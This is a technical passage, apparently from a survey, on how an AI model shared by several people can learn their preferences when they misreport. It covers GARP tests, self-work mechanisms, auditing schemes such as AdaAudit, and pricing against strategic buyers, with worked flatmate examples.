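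Ana's record fails. She took the car when the guest was cheaper, the guest when the quiet evening was cheaper, and the quiet evening when the car was cheaper. Any two of these weeks are compatible, but the three together form a cycle. Afriat's theorem, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) sets out, makes GARP an exact test: a record satisfies it if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function fits every choice. The theorem also gives a way to compute the answer. The assistant looks for a number $U_t$ (the worth of choice $t$) and a positive number $\lambda_t$ (the worth of an extra point in week $t$) such that, for every pair of weeks,

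$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

For Ana's three weeks, this requires $U_2 \le U_1 - 2\lambda_1$, $U_3 \le U_2 - 2\lambda_2$ and $U_1 \le U_3 - 2\lambda_3$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)$, which is impossible.

Economists often measure how serious a failure is by shrinking the budgets until the cycle disappears. Ana's cycle disappears when the budgets shrink to 80% of her spending, so she scores 0.8 on the usual index, the CCEI. According to *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), this score means that some utility function ranks each of her choices above anything more than 20% cheaper.

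Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, partly because a short record gives few chances to fail. If Ana chose at random between the two things she could afford each week, she would fail only one time in eight. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the use of random choice as a benchmark for such tests to Gary Becker in 1962.

Even with a longer record, GARP can't detect a person who inflates every value in proportion, which is the lie an assistant has most reason to expect. Suppose the car is worth 3 to Ana, the guest 2 and the quiet evening 1, and she reports 9, 6 and 3. Her reports put the options in the right order, so every choice that fits the true numbers also fits the false ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that if a utility function fits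 a record, any increasing transformation of it fits equally well.

An invented ranking also passes the test. If Ana likes the guest best but always answers as if she preferred the car to the guest and the guest to the quiet evening, her choices contain no cycle. Some auctions have bidding rules based on GARP. According to *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (2015), these rules ensure that some utility function is compatible with a bidder's history. Under such a rule, a bidder can't switch between incompatible sets of preferences but can keep to a false set throughout.

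A failed test can have innocent explanations too. Ana may have clicked the wrong thing in week 2, or an exam in week 3 may have made a quiet evening more valuable. An assistant that punished inconsistency would mostly punish careless people and would miss liars who kept their reports consistent. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask the user about a cycle than to punish it.

### Learning from work people do for themselves

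Ana can keep a false record consistent at no cost as long as her answers affect only what the assistant does. In the collegial mechanism that Fickinger and colleagues proposed, people first do some work for their own benefit and keep the rewards, and the assistant learns their preferences by watching. Principal $i$ chooses actions $\tau_i$ to maximize

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(\text{what the assistant then does}),$$

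where $\beta$ is the weight of their own work relative to the assistant's later action. Misleading the assistant now means doing the work in a way that suits them less.

Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$. A misleading action lowers a principal's reward from their own work by at least 1, and that reward is weighted by $\beta$. The assistant's action can be worth at most $M$ to them. If $\beta > M$, a principal never gains by misleading the assistant, whatever rule it uses to combine what it learns. (Fickinger and colleagues bound the reward at $M$ for each step, but for a task with several steps, this argument needs $M$ to bound the total.) If rewards can be fractions, the condition becomes $\beta > M/d$, where $d$ is the smallest gap between any principal's highest reward and their next-highest.

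This condition is hard to meet. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a gap of 1, people's own work must count more than ten times as much as the assistant's action, or over 91% of the total weight. With a gap of half a point, the threshold is 95%.

Giving a smaller weight to what people do themselves still reduces misreporting. Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties settled by chance. Ana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have split between her second and third choices. Voting for her favorite creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while voting for her second choice gives her 0.4, so she misreports. Now suppose that to vote for an option she must first do it once herself, and that this counts as much to her as the result of the vote. Honesty then gives her $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$ and misreporting gives her $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. Fickinger and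 colleagues found that, across all possible values that add up to 1, this change lowers the share of people who could gain by misreporting from 1/3 to 1/9. In their simulated grid world, however, the strategic person became honest only once their own work counted about 100 times as much as the robot's action.

The earlier workshop version by Fickinger and colleagues gives the condition in rounds. Each person acts for themselves for $T$ rounds and the robot then acts once. If a person's best option is worth $R$ and the next best is worth $\Delta$ less, any plan that is truthful less than a share $s$ of the time does worse than honesty once

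$$T > \frac{R}{(1-s)\,\Delta}.$$

With $R = 10$ and $\Delta = 1$, more than 100 rounds rule out every plan that is truthful less than 90% of the time. If the robot uses only each person's most frequent choice, it needs more than 20 rounds. But people gain much more by misleading an assistant that watches for a month and then decides for a year, so the watching period would have to grow with the number of decisions that depend on it.

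People's own choices also reveal mainly their favorites. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben, the middle one gives them the highest total, but neither would choose it alone. Fickinger and colleagues suggest carrying out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people work down their lists of preferences. With $L$ options, their scheme comes within a factor of order $\sqrt{L \log L}$ of the best possible total in the worst case. This doesn't help with decisions that nobody can make alone. For example, Ana can show how warm she likes her bedroom by paying for its radiator, but she can't show in this way how much she minds Ben's friend staying over.

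### Comparing people with one another

If people are alike, one person's reports can also be checked against other people's. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) studies a planner who hands out items one at a time and must give each person a fixed share. Everyone's values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which the planner doesn't know in advance.

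Their example shows what an exaggerator can gain. Two people share 300 items equally, and each values every item at a random number between 0 and 1. If both are honest and each item goes to whoever values it more, each gets a total value of 100. If the first reports 1 whenever her value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, she gets every item she values above 0.5, which raises her total to 112.5 and lowers the other person's to 75.

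Her reports are all zeros and ones, while the other person's are spread evenly. After each item, the planner compares the distribution of each person's reports with that of everyone else's, and it stops the whole allocation if the largest gap between the two cumulative curves exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ items. To avoid detection, a person must therefore keep their reports increasingly close to the true distribution, and Yin and colleagues proved that the possible gain shrinks in proportion. With $n$ people and $T$ items, nobody can gain more than order $\sqrt{nT\log(nT)}$ by lying while the others are honest, except with a small probability that the designer chooses. The bound covers gains both from winning more items now and from shifting the planner's later allocation rule in one's favor.

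The other people's reports effectively set a quota, so the planner doesn't need to know in advance how often anyone cares strongly. But the proof has to cover liars who adapt as they go, and its constants are so conservative that the planner would need about 86,000 items to catch even the crude exaggerator above at 95% confidence. An ordinary two-sample comparison would catch her within a few dozen items, but without the proof's guarantee.

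The method fails when people differ. Someone whose illness makes every cold night painful would stand out just as an exaggerator would, and the planner would stop the allocation for everybody. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that detecting lies among people with different distributions would require a completely different approach. The method also assumes that everyone else is honest, so it cannot detect exaggeration if everyone inflates their reports together.

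### Auditing at a fixed rate

An audit checks a person's claim against what the outcome was actually worth to them, so it can show that someone with unusual needs reported them truthfully. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) worked out how few audits an assistant needs.

In their model, $K$ principals ($K$ counted decisions in the discussion of quotas) share one resource, such as a car, over $T$ rounds. In each round, every principal learns the car's current value to them, a number between 0 and 1. Each value is drawn from that person's own distribution, independently across rounds and people. The principals know one another's distributions, but the assistant knows none of them. Everyone reports a value, and the assistant gives the car to one person or to nobody. It may audit the winner only afterwards, which reveals the car's true value to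 them. It can't charge money or undo a past allocation, so its only penalty is to withhold the car in future rounds. Regret is measured against always giving the car to the person who values it most.

In the simplest scheme, the highest report wins, the assistant audits the winner with a fixed probability $p$, and it permanently ignores anyone whose report turns out to be false. A lie can gain at most 1 in the current round, and it puts the person's whole future at risk. Honesty is therefore better whenever

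$$p \times (\text{expected future utility}) \ge 1.$$

People who expect too little from the future may still lie, but they can't do so for long. Someone who keeps winning with inflated reports does so about $1/p$ times on average before an audit exposes them. An honest principal thus loses at most $(K-1)/p$ to the other $K-1$ people. Since anyone may choose to be honest, nobody can end up with less than this in equilibrium. Adding up the losses of all $K$ principals gives

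$$\text{regret} \le \frac{K(K-1)}{p}, \qquad \text{expected audits} = pT.$$

Suppose three flatmates share a car over 10,000 rounds. With $p = 0.01$, the assistant makes about 100 audits and the regret is at most 600. With $p = 0.1$, it makes about 1,000 and the regret is at most 60. If each flatmate's values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best possible total is 8,750, so the bounds are 7% and 0.7% of that.

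This result holds in every equilibrium, not just the good ones, because the argument uses only the fact that each flatmate could be honest.

The scheme also treats unusual people better than a quota does. If the car really is worth 0.9 to Ana every day, she can say so every day, and each audit confirms it.

### Adjusting the audits to what each person has to lose

A fixed rate wastes audits on people with a long and valuable future, whom a small risk would deter, and checks people with little to lose too rarely. If the assistant knew that principal $i$ would gain $\mu_i$ per round on average under honest reporting, it could audit $i$'s wins in round $t$ with probability

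$$\frac{1}{(T-t)\,\mu_i},$$

or with certainty once this exceeds 1. The chance of an audit would then rise as the remaining rounds run out. Because the sum of $1/k$ for $k$ from 1 to $T$ grows only like $\log T$, so would the number of audits.

The assistant doesn't know $\mu_i$, and people who expect it to learn from their reports will shape them accordingly. The mechanism that Dai and colleagues call AdaAudit estimates how often each person wins instead. It assumes that at least one principal, whose identity it need not know, always values the resource at $c$ or more, and it leaves the resource unused if nobody reports at least $c$. A person who honestly wins a share $q_i$ of the rounds then gains at least $c\,q_i$ per round. With $\hat q_i$ as its estimate of that share, the assistant audits a win with probability

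$$\min\left(\frac{4(1+K^2)}{(T-t)\,\hat q_i\, c},\; 1\right).$$

The mechanism audits all of a person's wins until it has an estimate for them. If it catches someone overstating a value, it permanently excludes them and restarts all the estimates, because the remaining people will win more often.

Win counts can also mislead. Ana might report honestly for the first half of the estimation period, then misreport only if chance had already made the estimate inaccurate. Dai and colleagues use a simplified example to show that this timing could raise the chance of a badly wrong estimate from $1/T$ to about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Over $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that is an increase from 0.01% to about 1%.

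They solve this by letting people object. Whenever the assistant forms an estimate, it asks everyone whether to flag it as wrong, and a single flag makes it discard the estimate and keep counting. If it has greatly overestimated Ana's share, it will audit her too rarely, and the others have reason to object because she could then cheat them. If it has greatly underestimated her share, it will audit her too often, and she can object herself. In the equilibrium they describe, the others flag an estimate above four times the true share, and Ana flags one below a quarter of it. In the model, Ana's motive is weaker than the others', because an honest person loses nothing from an extra audit. In practice, audits are a nuisance, so she would have more reason to object.

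With these rules, there is an equilibrium in which

$$\text{regret} \le K^2, \qquad \text{expected audits} = O\!\left(\frac{K^3 \log T}{c}\right).$$

For the three flatmates, the regret is at most 9, however long they share the car. The second formula leaves out a constant, but we can approximate the number of audits from the audit probabilities. If each flatmate wins a third of the time and $c = 0.5$, the probability of an audit in round $t$ is $240/(T-t)$. It starts at 2.4% and reaches 100% for the last 240 rounds, so the expected total is about 1,135 audits, not counting those needed to form the estimates. Auditing at a fixed rate would require $p = 2/3$, or 6,667 audits, to guarantee a regret of at most 9.

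AdaAudit's savings depend on a long relationship. Over a million rounds, it would need about 2,240 audits, while a fixed rate of 10% would need 100,000. Over 365 rounds, a year of daily decisions, it would audit about 341. Ten thousand rounds would take 27 years of daily decisions, but only about three and a half months for an assistant that assigns a shared computer every 15 minutes. AdaAudit therefore suits automated allocation better than household decisions.

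Dai and colleagues proved only that at least one equilibrium achieves these figures. Other equilibria may be worse, for example if the flatmates don't flag bad estimates in the way the proof assumes. The fixed rate may be better for an assistant that can't influence which equilibrium people settle on, because its guarantee is weaker but covers every equilibrium.

### When little of the relationship remains

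Every scheme that punishes people through future losses deters them less as fewer rounds remain. With values spread between 0.5 and 1, each flatmate gains about 0.29 per round. An audit rate of 10% is sure to deter lying only while at least 35 rounds remain, and a rate of 1% needs at least 343. Once only three rounds remain, a flatmate who is about to move out, for example, has less than 1 left to lose, and even a certain audit may not deter them.

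People who rarely win have little to lose from the start, and Dai and colleagues use such people to prove that every mechanism incurs some regret. In their example, one principal always values the resource at 2/3. Each of the others usually values it at 1/3, but values it at 1 with a probability of only $1/(8T)$ in each of the $T$ rounds. These others expect an average of 1/8 of a high-value round over the whole relationship, so faking one is worth more to them than keeping a clean record. With $K$ principals, the regret is at least $(K-1)/64$ in every equilibrium, even if the assistant audits every round and knows all the distributions. For three flatmates, this lower bound is about 0.03, far below AdaAudit's guaranteed upper bound of 9, so there may be room for improvement.

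A second lower bound shows that audits are necessary. Suppose Ben values the car at 1 on a third of days and at 1/3 on the rest. Over 10,000 days he has about 3,333 high-value days, with a standard deviation of 47, so if he claims 33 extra, the total looks like chance. Dai and colleagues used small lies like this to prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T/\log T}$ if the expected number of audits over the whole relationship is below about 0.0004. Nobody has yet shown whether a fixed number of audits, independent of $T$, could keep the regret from growing.

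Both difficulties come partly from auditing too late. An assistant that checks a claim before it decides, for example by seeing Ana's hospital letter on Thursday rather than Saturday, can refuse the request if the claim is false, so the lie gains nothing. Dai and colleagues note that a planner who also knows the distributions can achieve the best allocation by checking first, even in a single decision.

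### Audits that give wrong answers

The revision of May 2026 extends AdaAudit to imperfect audits. Suppose the winner can push an audit's result up or down by as much as $\sigma$. Everyone then reports their true value plus $\sigma$, because the winner can make the audit agree. The highest report still comes from the person with the highest value, and both bounds stay the same. The assistant doesn't need to know $\sigma$. But this works only if everyone can push the result equally far. If Ben is better than Ana at defending an inflated claim, the order of the reports no longer matches the order of the values, and Dai and colleagues leave that case open.

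Random errors do more damage because they can exclude honest people. If each audit has a chance $\varepsilon$ of returning an arbitrary result, there is a set of strategies with

$$\text{regret} = O\!\left(K^2 + \frac{\varepsilon K^3}{c}\, T\log T\right),$$

from which nobody can gain more than the order of the second term by departing. When $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $1/\sqrt{T}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For three flatmates, 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however, the second term comes to about 50,000 before any hidden constant, while the best possible total is 8,750. At this scale the bound offers no protection.

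At a 1% error rate, about 1,135 audits produce about 11 wrong results, and each one that comes out too low permanently excludes an honest person. A real assistant should require several failed audits before excluding someone, or use a milder penalty. The theorems don't cover either rule, and a milder penalty would deter less misreporting.

### What an audit of a preference could be

Dai and colleagues have in mind organizations such as food banks, which can use surveys, utilization reports and operational audits to learn how much good an allocation did. An assistant might look at similar evidence, but all of it measures a preference indirectly.

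Usage is the easiest to observe. If Ben urgently claimed a car and never drove it, that is some evidence against him. But he may have wanted it in case his father had to go to hospital, and having a car available for that can be worth a great deal even if he never uses it. Ben can also fake usage by driving around the block. Doing so takes some time, though, which discourages small lies in the way the collegial mechanism does.

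An assistant can learn more about the reason behind a claim by checking whether the person follows through. If Ana asked to move a meeting so that she could finish a report, an assistant with access to her files can see whether she finished it. But some people would rather lose a few decisions than let an assistant examine their work to see whether they meant what they said.

The assistant could also ask Ana a week later how much the decision mattered, or whether she would give it up if she could choose again. But her answer would be another report, and she has a strong incentive to repeat her first one. Even an honest answer may differ from the original claim, because people misjudge what they will enjoy. If she expected a 9 and had a 5, AdaAudit would treat the difference as a lie and exclude her. For the three flatmates over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee for random errors is useful only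 if the error rate is well below 0.2%, and people are unlikely to predict their own satisfaction that accurately.

Factual claims, such as "I have a hospital appointment at ten", are easier to check than ratings of strength of feeling, such as "9 out of 10", which can't be shown to be plainly false. An assistant that asks for reasons instead of ratings would therefore have more to audit, but it would have to decide for itself how to weigh a hospital appointment against Ben's job interview, which is the judgment the ratings were supposed to supply.

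## Theory: learning from people who plan ahead

An assistant without quotas or audits could learn what people want by watching how they respond to its decisions. This works if people judge each decision on its merits. If they know the assistant is learning from them, they also think about what it will conclude and how that will affect them later. Computer scientists have studied this problem most closely for a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer.

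### Why ordinary learning fails

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed consider $T$ rounds of sales to the same buyer. In each round, the seller names a price between 0 and 1 and sees only whether the buyer accepts it. Standard learning algorithms for this task guarantee low regret in the ordinary sense, meaning they earn nearly as much as the best single price would have earned, given how the buyer actually behaved.

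Suppose the item is always worth 0.8 to the buyer and there are a million rounds. If she accepts every price up to 0.8, a standard algorithm soon settles near 0.8 and earns almost 800,000. If she refuses every price above 0.01, it settles near 0.01 and earns at most 10,000. Its ordinary regret is low in both cases, because 0.01 is the best price to charge a buyer who refuses to pay more. An algorithm that learns faster makes this worse, because the buyer gets the low price sooner.

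Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what it could have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts whenever the item is worth at least its price:

$$\text{strategic regret} = T\,p^*\,\Pr(v \ge p^*) - \text{expected revenue}.$$

Here $v$ is the item's value to the buyer and $p^*$ is the fixed price that would earn the most from a truthful buyer. In the example, $p^*$ is 0.8, so the buyer who holds out for 0.01 causes a strategic regret of at least 790,000. The buyer knows the seller's algorithm and chooses the strategy that maximizes her discounted surplus (value minus price). Amin and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers in search auctions also bid strategically.

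### Lowering the price slowly

The Monotone algorithm sets prices for a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a number $\beta$ slightly below 1 each time the buyer refuses, and leaves the price unchanged when she accepts.

Once the buyer starts accepting offers, she has no reason to stop. If she plans to refuse a later offer to get a lower price, she does better to refuse earlier and get the lower price for longer. So she only has to choose when to start accepting. Each further refusal lowers every later price a little, but she goes without the item on offer now.

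If $\beta$ is very close to 1, another refusal saves her little, but the price takes a long time to fall to a level that even an honest buyer would accept. Amin and colleagues set $\beta = \sqrt{T}/(1+\sqrt{T})$. Over a million rounds, this lowers the price by about 0.1% per refusal, so an honest buyer with a value of 0.8 refuses 224 times before she accepts. With $H$ for the buyer's effective horizon and the natural logarithm, they proved that

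$$\text{strategic regret} \le \sqrt{T}\left(4vH + 2v\log\tfrac{1}{v}\right) + v.$$

The table applies this bound to the example, in which a truthful buyer would pay 800,000. Its last column shows the actual regret if the buyer starts accepting when it is best for her.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Upper bound on regret | Bound as share of 800,000 | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
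| 0.9 | 10 | 32,358 | 4% | about 7,900 (1%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 320,358 | 40% | about 72,500 (9%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,200,358 | 400% | about 400,000 (50%) |

The bound is useless in the last row, since a seller can't lose more than the 800,000 it hoped to earn. The actual losses are smaller but follow the same pattern. The buyer refuses to buy until the price falls to about $v/(1 + H/\sqrt{T})$, so when her effective horizon reaches $\sqrt{T}$, here 1,000 rounds, she pays only about half what the item is worth to her.

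### Testing prices before using them

The Phased algorithm handles a buyer whose value varies randomly from round to round. It uses a fixed list of prices and divides time into phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each phase, it tests every price for a set number of rounds, whatever the buyer does. For the rest of the phase, it charges the price that earned the most in those tests. Suppose there are five prices, each tested for a number of rounds equal to the square root of the phase's length. Testing then takes 160 rounds of a 1,024-round phase, or about 16%, and 1,280 rounds of a 65,536-round phase, or about 2%.

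After the tests, the buyer has no reason to lie, because her later decisions in that phase don't affect any price. During the tests, a lie may get her a lower price for the rest of the phase, but she first has to refuse an item she wants or buy one that costs too much. Everything she could gain from the end of the tests onward is worth at most $H$ to her. If she loses at least 0.1 from each lie, she can't profit from more than 22 lies per phase at $\gamma = 0.9$, or 238 at $\gamma = 0.99$, however long the phase is. The number of tests keeps growing, so her lies eventually can't change which price looks best.

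This argument covers only lies that cause the buyer a noticeable loss. She loses almost nothing by lying when the price is very close to her value. Amin and colleagues therefore assume that demand changes smoothly with the price, so two nearly equal prices earn nearly equal revenue.

If the number of tests per price is the phase's length raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the regret is of order $T^{\alpha} + H^{1/\alpha}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A higher $\alpha$ means more testing, which reduces revenue but protects against more patient buyers. With a suitable $\alpha$, the regret is sublinear if $H$ grows like any power of $T$ below 1, whereas Monotone's bound is sublinear only for powers below 1/2.

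### What a patient buyer costs any seller

Amin and colleagues also proved that every pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least $H/12$ against some buyer. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, adapted the proof to sellers whose rule makes honesty the buyer's best strategy, and raised the bound to $H/4$ by considering buyers who value the item at 1/2 or 1. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

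1. Start with a single sale, and let $R$ be the seller's expected revenue from a buyer with value 1/2. She won't pay more on average than she gets, so she must receive the item with probability at least $2R$. A buyer with value 1 could imitate her, which would leave the imitator with a surplus of at least $2R - R = R$. The seller therefore loses at least $R$ on the buyer with value 1 and $1/2 - R$ on the buyer with value 1/2. The two losses add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.
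2. Now take any algorithm for repeated sales and let each buyer respond in the way that is best for her. Pick one round at random, with chances proportional to her discount weights, and treat its price and decision as a single sale. Neither buyer would gain by imitating the other in this sale, because she could have imitated her in every round of the original game. By the first step, the seller's average loss against one of them is at least 1/4. The discount weights add up to $H$, so the discounted total is at least $H/4$.
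3. The seller counts all rounds equally, and counting later rounds in full can't reduce its loss. A buyer may sometimes overpay to get better prices later, but at no point does she expect to lose on the remaining rounds as a whole.

If the buyer doesn't discount the future, $H$ equals $T$ and the seller loses at least $T/4$. The seller can easily learn about the buyer's values but has trouble using what it learns. If it chose all its prices at random, she would have no reason to lie, and it would soon learn from her decisions how her values are distributed. But if it uses her decisions to set later prices, she decides differently. Against a buyer who doesn't discount, the seller can do no better than run the same one-off sale every round and ignore her past decisions.

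### Waiting before using an answer

A buyer who does discount the future gains less from a lie if its effects come later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, built a general method on this idea. (In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other responds.) The learner waits $D$ rounds before using any response. A lie told now can then affect only decisions that are at least $D$ rounds away. If no decision is worth more than 1, everything from that point on is worth at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ to the person today. This is no more than a chosen small amount $\varepsilon$ if

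$$D = \lceil H \log(H/\varepsilon) \rceil ,$$

so nobody gains by telling a lie that costs them more than $\varepsilon$ now. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the wait is 70 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, 922 at 0.99 and 11,513 at 0.999. In the pricing game, the buyer then misleads the seller only when the price is within 0.01 of her value. The seller still needs an algorithm that tolerates these small errors.

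The simplest way to add the delay is to run $D$ copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets the answer from its last turn before its next one. But the copies don't share what they learn, so the regret can be up to $D$ times as large. For a buyer with a fixed value, Haghtalab and colleagues found a method with less regret, based on binary search. The seller keeps a range that must contain the value, at first 0 to 1, and offers a price in the middle. If the buyer accepts 0.5, the seller concludes only that her value is at least 0.25, which allows for a lie of up to a quarter of the range. Each answer therefore cuts the range to three quarters of its width. During each wait, the seller keeps selling by charging a price safely below her value. As the range narrows, this price gets closer to her value.

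In the example with a million rounds, the losses in their proof add up to a regret of at most about 300 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 3,700 at 0.99 and 49,000 at 0.999. The last bound is 6% of the benchmark, whereas Monotone loses 50% against the same buyer. In general, the regret is of order $\log T + H \log H$, and the lower bound shows that regret of at least order $H$ is unavoidable.

If the buyer's value varies, the seller can rotate through a list of prices and drop a price once the delayed data show that another earns more, even allowing for small lies. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{T} + H$, up to logarithmic factors, so the buyer's patience, $H$, adds to the loss instead of multiplying it.

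These methods require the seller to know how patient the buyer is. A seller who doesn't know this can run several searches side by side, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Longer delays make a search slower but more reliable, so when the searches disagree, the seller trusts the ones with longer delays. For a buyer with a fixed value, this raises the regret to roughly $\log T \cdot (H + \log T)$.

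The delay would be a bigger problem for a household. An assistant that makes one shared decision a day would have to wait ten weeks before using each answer at $\gamma = 0.9$, and two and a half years at $\gamma = 0.99$. If Ana broke her leg, the assistant would keep treating her as someone who doesn't need the car until the wait was over.

Delay also doesn't deter lies that benefit the liar immediately. The buyer in the pricing game has no such lies to tell, because in today's sale alone she does best by accepting any price below her value. But Ana wins tonight's argument about the heating by saying 10. The assistant would first need a rule that makes honesty best in each single decision, and the impossibility results for single decisions leave few good rules of that kind.

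### People who keep options to themselves

A person can also mislead a learner by leaving something out. Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues studied this in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2024), using the example of a client who regularly hires workers through an online platform. Only the platform knows which workers it has. The client wants good work, while the platform prefers people who finish quickly and can move on to the next job. In each round, the client announces a minimum standard and the platform proposes one worker. If the platform hides its best people, the client may conclude that they don't exist and lower the standard.

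The client can respond by raising the standard in steps and waiting before it draws conclusions from what the platform proposes. A platform that hides the only worker who meets the standard gives up its benefit from that job, so the client must wait long enough for that loss to outweigh any later gain. If every worker is worth at least $y_{\min}$ to the platform, the wait must be about $H\log(H/y_{\min})$ rounds. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 70 rounds for $y_{\min} = 0.01$ and 162 rounds for $y_{\min} = 10^{-6}$. The client's regret is of order $H\log(H/y_{\min}) + \log T$, regardless of the number of workers.

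If $y_{\min}$ is as small as $e^{-T}$, the wait would have to be longer than the whole relationship, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then achieve sublinear regret. The same holds if the platform doesn't discount the future. Similarly, if a Friday meeting is worth almost nothing to the colleague who prefers Tuesday, she loses almost nothing by hiding that she is free on Friday, and even a very long delay may not change her mind.

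A client who doesn't know $y_{\min}$ can still do well with a large pool of workers, as long as the differences between workers matter to both sides in nearly the same proportion. If neighboring workers differ by at most $d$ in their value to the client, the regret includes a term of order $dT$, which no algorithm can avoid in general.

### Limiting the influence of each report

Huh and Kandasamy's own method is closer to a shared assistant's situation. It covers many people at once, doesn't need payments, and lets the planner pursue any objective, including average welfare. It combines a learning algorithm that no single report can influence much with an occasional lottery that leaves people worse off if they lie.

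Suppose an assistant orders one dish for the whole flat every evening and learns from everyone's reports which of three dishes suits them best. The choice on any evening depends only on past reports, so nobody can gain tonight by lying, but a false report can still affect later dinners. The assistant uses a standard algorithm called Hedge, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to

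$$\exp(\eta \times \text{its total score so far}),$$

where the score is how well the option would have served the objective, according to the reports. If $\eta$ is small, the probabilities shift slowly. Changing the reports from one evening can't raise or lower the probability of any dish by more than a factor of $e^{4\eta}$. This is a form of differential privacy, a property that computer scientists developed to ensure that an algorithm's output reveals little about any one person's data. Here it means that a lie has little effect.

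With probability $\lambda$, the assistant runs a lottery instead, which Huh and Kandasamy call a commitment mechanism. It could, for example, pick one flatmate and two dishes at random and order whichever of the two that person ranked higher. Anyone who gives a false ranking then risks a worse dinner. If the average cost of a lie in the lottery is at least $b$, honesty is best for everyone, provided that the others are honest too, when

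$$\lambda \ge \frac{16\,\eta\,A}{b}.$$

$A$ measures how far ahead people look. It is at most their effective horizon and at most the number of rounds in which they take part, so people who use an assistant only occasionally count as short-sighted even if they are patient. The proof works backward from the last round, where a lie can't influence anything later and the lottery leaves the liar worse off. If people are honest in the last round, honesty is also best in the round before, and so on.

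The resulting regret is of order $(\log N + 1/b)\sqrt{AT}$, where $N$ is the number of options or rules that the assistant chooses among. But the lottery can take up a large share of the decisions. For two flatmates who value the three dishes at −1, 0 and 1 in some order, a false ranking lowers the liar's payoff by at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac16$ on average. With $A = 10$ and a million dinners, the recommended settings make $\lambda$ about 30%. Reducing it to 3% would take a hundred million dinners. The guarantee also depends on everyone else being honest, so it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which several people lie.

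### Misreporting to one's own agent

In the settings discussed so far, a single learner serves or faces everyone. People may instead each have their own software agent, which learns to act for them against other people's agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, showed that people can gain by lying even to their own agents.

In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of $1 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the amounts they produce. Both firms have a production cost of 1/2 per unit. Each firm reports its cost to its agent, and the agents then adjust production over many rounds until neither could do better given what the other produces.

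| Reported costs | Amounts produced | Price | Actual profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 (one lies) | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (both lie) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce too much. The other agent responds by producing less, which helps the lying firm more than the overproduction hurts it. The liar's profit rises by 12.5%, while the honest firm's falls by 44%. The other firm has the same incentive to lie, and in the equilibrium where both do, each earns 28% less than if both had been honest. This resembles what happens to Ana and Ben when both always say 10.

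The false report works because it commits the agent to behavior that the other agent has to adapt to. It doesn't always hurt the other player. In another example by Kolumbus and Nisan, one player has an action that is best for her whatever the other does, and honesty earns her 2. If she misreports her payoffs, her agent uses a different action part of the time, the other agent adapts, and her payoff rises to nearly 3.5. If the other player then misreports too, they end up with nearly 3 and 4, both more than they would earn if both were honest.

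A rule that makes honesty the best strategy in a single decision may not do so when learning agents act for people. In a companion paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users gain by misreporting their values to their agents in second-price auctions, where people bidding directly do best by bidding honestly. In first-price auctions, where people bidding directly should bid below their true values, users prefer to tell their agents the truth. Giving each flatmate a personal assistant to negotiate with the others' assistants would therefore not remove the incentive to misreport.

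### How an assistant differs from a seller

The more a seller learns about how much a buyer values something, the more it can charge her. An assistant that works for Ana has no such aim, so she only benefits if it learns how warm she likes her own bedroom. Conflict arises when the assistant also serves other people, such as Ben, who shares the washing up with her. Suppose the assistant is learning how many evenings off from washing up Ana needs in return for cooking on Sundays. One would be enough, but she turns down every offer below three, just as a buyer might hold out for a lower price. The assistant learns to offer three, and Ben has to wash up on the two extra evenings.

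The lower bound of $H/4$ therefore doesn't apply directly to assistants. It counts everything the buyer keeps as a loss, whereas an assistant that tries to maximize its principals' total benefit loses only when a decision goes against the person who cares more. If only one person wanted an item, the assistant could give it to her and have no regret. Patience can even help an assistant, as with quotas spread over time. But an assistant faces the seller's problem whenever it changes its rule in response to past reports, as with quotas based on last year's requests.

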